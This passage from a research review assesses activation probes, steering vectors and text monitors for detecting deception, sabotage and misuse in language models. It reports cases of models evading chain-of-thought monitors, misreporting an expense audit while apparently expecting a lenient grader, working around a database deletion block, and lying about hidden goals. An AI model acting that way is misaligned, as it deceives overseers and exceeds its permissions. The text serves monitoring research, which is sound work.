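Sadeghi and Becker used models from more than one family, which makes their study a harder test in that respect. The models differ in training data and tokenizer but are similar in size. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, using only the last token of each. This avoids having to match tokens between different tokenizers, because the two models only need to end at the same point in the text. A monitor that scores every token of a reply would still have to match them.

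The tests for truthfulness and sentiment covered all six ordered pairs of models, giving 12 cases. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

A loss of 10% to 20% can mean many more false alarms. Qwen's own truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.961, while the probe carried over from Llama kept 81% of the margin above 0.5, for an AUROC of about 0.87. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that catches 90% of the positive examples would also flag about 11% of the negative ones with Qwen's own probe and 37% with the carried probe.

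Sadeghi and Becker correct for this ceiling by measuring the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. The carried probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance and beat steering in only 9 of the 12 cases. They still won all six truthfulness cases, but only three of the six sentiment cases. The 12 cases come from just three models, so they are not independent. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under the thresholds that the researchers set beforehand.

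A map's overall fit doesn't show how well a probe or steering vector will transfer. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text but only 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts, where the probes still transferred well. A map can miss most of the variation and still preserve the small part that a probe uses. Maps into Gemma had the best fit on neutral text, yet truthfulness vectors carried into Gemma steered worst.

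Their third concept is closer to a trait, because its label depends on the model. For each of 4,000 factual questions, they recorded whether a model answered correctly in any of six attempts. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer. Even so, a carried probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The carried steering vectors were much less consistent, with 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own vector in making the model say that it didn't know.

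This is encouraging for monitoring because it suggests that a probe fitted to one model's behaviour can detect the corresponding behaviour in another. But the model had declined to answer most of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The probe may therefore mainly detect that a question is obscure, which would differ little between these models.

### A reasoning habit in models up to 235 billion parameters

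*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest jump in size, carrying a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a model second-guess itself less while it reasons through mathematics problems, so it affects a reasoning style rather than a trait such as deceptiveness.

Vitenko found the direction with two models, one that writes an explanation of an activation and one that rebuilds the activation from the explanation. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution by the 1.7B model, each just before text expressing self-doubt, and edited each explanation to predict that the solution would continue instead. The steering direction was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original explanations.

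The direction shortened solutions by 30% in the 1.7B model and by 30% to 35% in the larger ones. Random directions sent through the same maps made solutions slightly longer, so the maps alone don't explain the effect. The direction also shortened solutions more than mean-difference vectors computed in the 8B and 30B models themselves, but it was found by a different method. When Vitenko carried a mean-difference vector from the 1.7B model to the 8B model, it saved 22% of tokens, compared with 27% for the 8B model's own mean-difference vector.

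The right steering strength didn't transfer between models, so Vitenko had to choose it separately for each one using development questions. The chosen value was twice as high for the 235B model as for the 8B and 30B models. At a still higher strength, the 235B model often kept generating text until it reached the token limit. On hard competition problems, steering also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points.

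The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, has about 138 times as many as the smallest, with 1.7 billion, but only twice the width (4,096 compared with 2,048). Directions carried over from the smallest model can therefore span up to half of the largest model's dimensions. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. A model that small typically has a width of around 768, less than a tenth of Llama-3.1-70B's 8,192.

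### Unsafe tool use in models up to 70 billion parameters

Bonás and colleagues studied models' tendency to propose harmful tool calls when a user asks for them. They carried steering directions from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, from Ministral-3-8B to 14B and from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B, using maps fitted only on harmless requests. Each map first reduced the small model's activations to their 256 main directions of variation, so it could carry much less information than a full-width map.

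Steering away from the behaviour lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 8 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35 in Llama-3.1-70B. The procedure found no suitable strength for Qwen, which made no eligible calls to suppress during development. Steering changed the models' performance on ordinary tool tasks by less than 3 percentage points.

Two findings make these results less clear. The researchers also steered towards the behaviour, and in Llama-3.1-70B a direction computed from shuffled labels raised the rate by 47 points, compared with 28 for the carried direction. Shuffled labels carry no information about unsafe calls, so some of the effect in that model may come from a more general disturbance. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the length of the added vector alone doesn't explain it. The measured reduction in the 70B model also ranged from 12 to 39 points,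 depending on which language model judged the calls.

Directions carried over from the small models had no consistent advantage over the large models' native directions. When steering towards the behaviour, the carried direction was stronger for Qwen, while the native one was stronger for Ministral and Llama, with strengths chosen separately for each. A developer who can collect enough labelled responses from the large model therefore has little reason to prefer a carried direction.

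### Using a reader built for the small model

An experimenter can carry a sparse autoencoder to a larger model, though not as a single direction, because it is nonlinear. Folding the maps to and from the larger model into its encoder and decoder turns it into an autoencoder for that model. Chen and colleagues did this without further training. For Gemma-2, the transferred autoencoder left 42% of the variance unexplained in the 9B model, compared with 21% for the original in the 2B model.

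The dictionary carried over from the small model worked better as a starting point for training than as a finished tool. In the Pythia models, training that began from a carried dictionary reached a high level of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. This helps when the dictionary budget limits what a developer can find, but the developer still has to train on the large model's activations.

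Vitenko also tested the pair of models that puts activations into words, leaving the pair unchanged and using maps to translate the larger models' activations for it. The pair preserved 0.632 of the variance on the 1.7B model's own activations, but only 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model. Vitenko didn't test the 235B model this way. The maps alone preserved 0.584 for the 8B model and 0.686 for the 30B model, so most of the loss came from putting the activations into words.

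Explained variance doesn't show whether the reader detects anything specific to the larger model. To test this, Vitenko compared explanations at about 964 points in reasoning texts where the 1.7B model and a larger one were given the same words but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the explanations captured each model's own state, they should differ accordingly, but the correlation between the difference in explanations and the difference in likelihood was only 0.07 to 0.19. The explanations mostly described the text that both models had been given.

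A serious concern for monitoring is that a probe mapped from a small model to a large one could score well on a test where the text reveals the trait, yet miss a trait that only the large model has at that moment. The test set should therefore include cases where the two models behave differently after reading the same text.

### Choosing layers and finding traits that the small model lacks

Every map also requires choosing a layer in each model. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model, then chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated most strongly with that layer's. Vitenko used the same relative depth, about 0.7, in all the models. In the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, but layer 18 was too weak, so exact matching doesn't seem necessary for that direction. It could matter more for evaluation awareness, where the apparent best layer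 is much less stable.

Bonás and colleagues chose the layer in each model by fitting probes to that model's labelled responses. In Llama, this paired layer 26 of 32 in the small model with layer 78 of 80 in the large one. This uses labels from the large model, but mapping is supposed to make those labels unnecessary. Sadeghi and Becker also used labels from the target model, to set how strongly the probe corrects for correlated noise. The dense Pythia probe is the clearest example of a readout that needed no labels from the larger model.

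No choice of layer helps if the small model doesn't represent the trait. Marks and Tegmark found that the 7B LLaMA-2 model represented truth less consistently than the 70B model. A probe transferred from the smaller model would carry over its inconsistencies. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared dictionary features in the two GPT-2 models. Features for sentence structure mostly transferred fairly well, whereas features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

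Traits are closer to meaning than to sentence structure. A 2B model might represent deception as saying something false, while a much larger one also represents misleading someone with true statements. A probe carried over from the small model would detect the first kind and could miss the second. Its developer might not notice, because all the labelled examples came from a model that only deceived by saying false things.

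### Which experiments concern traits

Only two of the studies carry something that clearly counts as a behavioural disposition, and both test steering.

| Subject | Kind | What the researchers carried | Largest receiving model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and multiple-choice dispositions | Trait | Steering vector | 9B | Bello and colleagues |
| Unsafe tool use | Trait | Steering vector | 70B | Bonás and colleagues |
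| Second-guessing in reasoning | Style | Steering vector | 235B | Vitenko |
| Language of the reply | Language | Steering vector | 9B | Chen and colleagues |
| Truth and sentiment | Property of the text | Probe and steering vector | 12B | Sadeghi and Becker |
| Questions the model can't answer | Model's knowledge | Probe and steering vector | 12B | Sadeghi and Becker |
| Eight classification tasks | Property of the text | Probe | 355M | Chen and colleagues |

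The probe results come from models of similar size or from very small ones. The evidence from large models comes from steering, which seems harder to transfer, so a reasonable guess is that trait probes would do at least as well. A fairly small experiment could check this. Researchers could fit a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B, carry it to the 70B model, and compare it with a probe trained directly on the 70B model and with a probe run on the 8B model given only the text. If the carried probe didn't beat the one run on the 8B model, the map between the models would have added nothing.

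## Monitoring traits in frontier models

A frontier developer can read its large model's activations directly, so it doesn't need to transfer a probe from a smaller model. Google and OpenAI already run activation classifiers on deployed models, but the ones they describe are designed to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. Published readings of traits such as deception come mostly from pre-release audits or from open models.

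### Misuse monitors and trait monitors

OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says these classifiers cover sensitive subject areas and can intervene while the model is running. With GPT-6 Astra, the company also runs a monitor for misconduct by the model itself, such as exceeding its permissions. OpenAI says this monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and doesn't mention activations.

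Misuse is easier to label than deception. Security experts can label a request for help with a database attack once and reuse that label for every model, whereas the label for a deceptive reply depends on what the model believes. A misuse probe that works well is therefore weak evidence that a deception probe would work on the same model, although many of the engineering problems are the same.

Developers have reasons to want trait monitors that don't rely on text. Astra-class models could get past monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, when OpenAI instructed them to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that audits are becoming very hard and will need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability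 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

### Readings from inside Claude

Anthropic looked for hidden reasoning in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, using a natural-language autoencoder. This tool turns the activation at each token into a short description in words, much like the pair of models that Vitenko used on Qwen. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with transcripts, looking for places where the descriptions contradicted the model's stated reasoning or included information missing from the visible text.

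In one transcript, Opus 5 was auditing expenses, and two policy rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt never mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another transcript, the model worked around a block on deleting rows from a database, and the descriptions suggested that it wrongly assumed the user had approved this.

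A monitor that read only the text could have detected the missing note, but not the thought about a grader. However, Anthropic ran the tool on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the results don't show how often the tool would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The activations also came from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model.

The descriptions may be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of third-party notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, warns that a similar tool may confabulate. According to the notes, Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence if it appears consistently at several positions. This consistency check helps filter out random errors, but a tool that relies on the surrounding text, as Vitenko's seemed to, could repeat the same error at every position.

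Anthropic has also used vectors for emotions and character traits. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) motivates this by arguing that training pushes a model to act like a character, and that the model may develop internal machinery that resembles human psychology. To build an emotion vector, researchers contrast activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. According to *Section 4b* of the same notes, steering Mythos Preview towards peaceful or relaxed states led to more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration, caution or perfectionism led to fewer. A monitor that treated calm as a sign of safety would have rated the more destructive states as safer. However, these steering results don't show how accurately the vectors detect emotions or traits.

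For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited internal representations of evaluation awareness and ran behavioural audits on the steered model. This is a sensible way to check whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test, but it works only if the inhibited vectors represent evaluation awareness. In open models, such vectors often respond to a prompt's format instead.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

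*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates, though for detecting misuse rather than traits. The team fitted probes to a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The fitting data included short attacks, ordinary traffic, multi-turn conversations and harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The researchers made the long test prompts by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. Most were at least a hundred times longer than the short prompts, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

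A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average. Using the highest single-token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

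As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues used a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network, then slides a ten-token window along the prompt. It averages the token scores in each window using learned attention weights, which give some tokens more influence than others. The final score is the highest window average. The next table compares this probe with some alternatives. The jailbreaks in the table are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, and the new ones hide an attack inside a story.

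| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens only | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
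| Attention probe also fitted to long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The sliding window solved most of the length problem without any long prompts in the fitting data. Fitting on long prompts also worked, but training took 22 times the computing resources. Neither approach did much to improve detection of attacks that build up over several turns, even though the fitting data contained such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied fitting data to generalise broadly, and that probes are still far from robust to jailbreaks.

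They chose each threshold on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The overall test error, which also weights the different mistakes, was 2.64% for the sliding-window probe and 2.04% for Flash. According to the paper's text, a variant of the probe outperformed every language model, but its error in the results table is 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The probe has a clearer advantage in cost, which is over 10,000 times lower. Using the probe for most prompts and Flash only for the 8% where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

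A trait monitor would face the same length problem, because a deceptive remark may take up one sentence of an agent's day-long run.

### Larger probes and wider spans

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth et al., October 2026) tested four probe designs that varied in their number of parameters and in how many layers and tokens they read at once. The tests covered nine open models: five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3.

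All four designs read activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The linear and MLP designs use a separate probe on the last token at each layer and average the results. The early-fusion probe joins the activations from all six layers at every token of the final exchange and projects them down to 64 dimensions. It then classifies the exchange from the average of these vectors and from how their entries vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

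The main test was SHADE-Arena, which gives an agent with tools an ordinary task and, in some runs, a second task to carry out in secret. After each tool call, the experimenters added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They filled in "Yes" and "No" as answers and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The table shows the results for Kimi K3.

| Probe | What it combines | Parameters | AUROC |
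|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Scores from single tokens | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP | Scores from single tokens | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Early fusion | Activations across layers and tokens | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Activations across layers and tokens | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The MLP probe has the most parameters but did worse than both wide-span probes, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the other larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other. A wide-span probe is probably worth trying, but it may not beat a linear one.

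Fitting the probes on more transcripts also raised their scores, which hadn't levelled off at about 153,000. Most of these transcripts contained simple falsehoods in conversation rather than sabotage by agents, so the probes generalised to quite a different setting.

Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. This fits the idea that traits are easier to read in larger models, but width can't be the whole reason. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B both have a width of 4,096, and the 122B model is narrower than either.

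The researchers counted steps before the agent began its secret task as negatives, which addresses the problem with Kumar's probes. The instruction to do the task was already in the prompt at those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged them too.

### What a probe adds to reading the text

A probe is useful as an extra monitor only if it finds something that a reader of the text would miss, or finds the same things with less compute. On SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a strict threshold, with false alarms at 1% of steps. There, the early-fusion probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the misbehaving steps than a Kimi K3 monitor.

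This comparison favours the probes somewhat. The text monitors received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, and the experimenters set the thresholds on the test data. Monitors from commercial providers did poorly because the providers blocked many of the requests. The follow-up question also helped the probes by hinting at what they were meant to detect. On BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, the question was directly about a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false positives in long runs.

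Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues as an example of probes matching or beating text-only monitors. That study assessed deception probes by how much a monitor gains from access to a model's internals. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a study in which such access did not improve the performance of an agent that audits other models.

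Text monitors can't separate lies from honest statements when the same words are a lie from one model and honest from another. To create such cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B with different hidden goals. Each version denied having its own goal, which was a lie, and denied having other goals, which was true. The axial probe separated the two kinds of denial with an AUROC of at least 0.90 in five of the eight versions.

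Yet reading activations may not have been necessary even here. The researchers also asked each version "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. A model can answer "yes" after lying while its output probabilities still indicate the lie. Developers should therefore compare a probe with the model's output probabilities as well as with its text.

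*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucination, the confident statement of false information. Seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters answered 500 trivia questions. The researchers tried to predict which answers were wrong using linear probes and, separately, a confidence score calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The scores were 0.711 for confidence and 0.668 for the probe in Pythia-410M, and 0.752 and 0.671 in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap in the results table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the abstract gives it as 0.157. With 500 questions, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But the researchers reported each probe at its best layer and token position, which should have favoured the probe.

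A probe can give a warning before the first word of the answer, when confidence in the answer can't yet be calculated. In these models the early warning was weak, with an AUROC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. Confidence is also a better baseline for detecting mistakes than lies, since a model can assign high probability to a false answer when it is lying. Kumar found that next-token uncertainty explained almost none of the deception probe's success in Gemma 3.

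### Instructed lies, trained lies and size

In informal discussions, researchers disagree about how much one can learn about large models from small ones. Some have the impression that interpretability tools give cleaner results on models such as Claude than on open models of 27 or 70 billion parameters. Others point out that many findings from small models have not held in larger ones.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the broadest test. It evaluated four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors were a judge model that read the chain of thought, the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a probe that read activations as the model answered the question "did you lie?", and a detector that used the model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions.

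The models lied about trivia because a system prompt told them to or gave them a reason to. All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general capability index. This supports the optimistic view that traits stay readable as models grow, at least for prompted lies.

The results were much worse when the models had been trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide a belief or behaviour. One version treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The next table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly classified. Guessing scores 0.5.

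| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates how well the judge detects such lies, because Cooney and colleagues kept only those whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

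The first probe still scored lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold made it almost useless. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread for lies and honest replies, an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.54 at a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies. The best threshold would raise this only to 0.68, which is still too low for a good monitor.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of the same trained models, with AUROCs above 0.9 for several. They used far more varied fitting data and wider probes. They also selected the test replies differently, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the probes.

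Both sides of the informal dispute could be right. A larger model may represent lying more clearly while a particular probe fails to detect it because the new lies, prompts or threshold differ from the old ones. Cooney and colleagues tested how capability affects detection only for prompted lies, so nobody knows whether detection of trained lies also improves with size. They also cite earlier work in which a similar deception probe performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The impression of cleaner structure in Claude may partly reflect better tools and selected examples.

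### Checks for a new, larger model

A developer with a new model should first refit the probe on that model's activations and check the labels, because they may depend on what the model knows. A probe mapped from a smaller model is at best a useful comparison. The same applies to a fine-tuned version of a model. Fine-tuning broke Gilg's preference probe on Qwen, and Cooney and colleagues refitted their detectors for each of the 13 trained versions.

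The developer next has to choose a layer, because the best relative depth in an old model may be wrong for the new one. Good and bad layers often look the same on clean data, so the developer should choose using validation data that differs from the fitting data, then test on a third set. For a similar reason, Kramár and colleagues took their ordinary traffic for fitting and validation from different Google products. The developer can instead combine several layers, as all the probes in *Telling FIBS* do.

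Large probes can also vary with their random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each Gemini probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical version, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the choice of design made a difference of 3.9 points.

The test data should then include writing styles, personas and context lengths that the fitting data lacks. If the probe fails on a style, adding other styles to the fitting data may help, as it did in Gemma 3. To test context length, the developer can place honest and deceptive versions of the same reply in both a short conversation and a very long one.

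Models that switch personas may be harder to monitor. One of the hidden-goal models in *Telling FIBS* steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally for users on a free plan. It denied having the goal to both groups. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denials were not lies. Whether or not they were lies, an auditor who talked only to that persona would have missed the goal.

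The developer should compare the probe with a text monitor and with the model's own yes/no probabilities on the same test cases. Some of those cases should have identical text but different correct labels, like the denials above, because only these can show that the probe uses information beyond the text of the conversation.

The developer should set the threshold last, using harmless traffic from the new model's intended use. A small error in the threshold can have a large effect. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake in the threshold code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, the share of deceptive replies the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73%. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

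### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a good threshold can produce mostly false alarms if the trait is rare. In Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5, attempts to get around safety classifiers, network restrictions or access controls occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

Suppose a million conversations contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, it raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 in 112 of its 10,089 alarms is real.

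| Monitor | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with 1% false positives | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Same probe, stricter threshold | 46 | 100 | 31% |
| Probe, then a second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The second row uses a lower false positive rate of 0.01% and assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread. At that rate, the probe misses more than half of the deceptive conversations, although its AUROC is still 0.995. In the third row, every alarm from the original probe goes to a second monitor that keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. This works best if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

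A language model that reads the text is a natural second check for misuse, as in the Gemini cascade, but it is less suited to checking traits. If the probe correctly flags a lie that the text doesn't reveal, a model that reads only the text will probably dismiss the flag. The second check would have to use other evidence, such as the monitored model's answers to follow-up questions or a record of what its tools returned.

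When a monitor scores every step an agent takes, false alarms can add up. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of harmless 100-step runs will have at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. The developer should therefore measure them per run as well as per step.

Measuring very low rates also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs about 30,000 independent harmless conversations without an alarm. There is enough harmless traffic for that. Recall is harder to measure because it requires real examples of the trait. If the trait appears in 100 of every million conversations, a developer would have to search 10,000 conversations, on average, to find one example.
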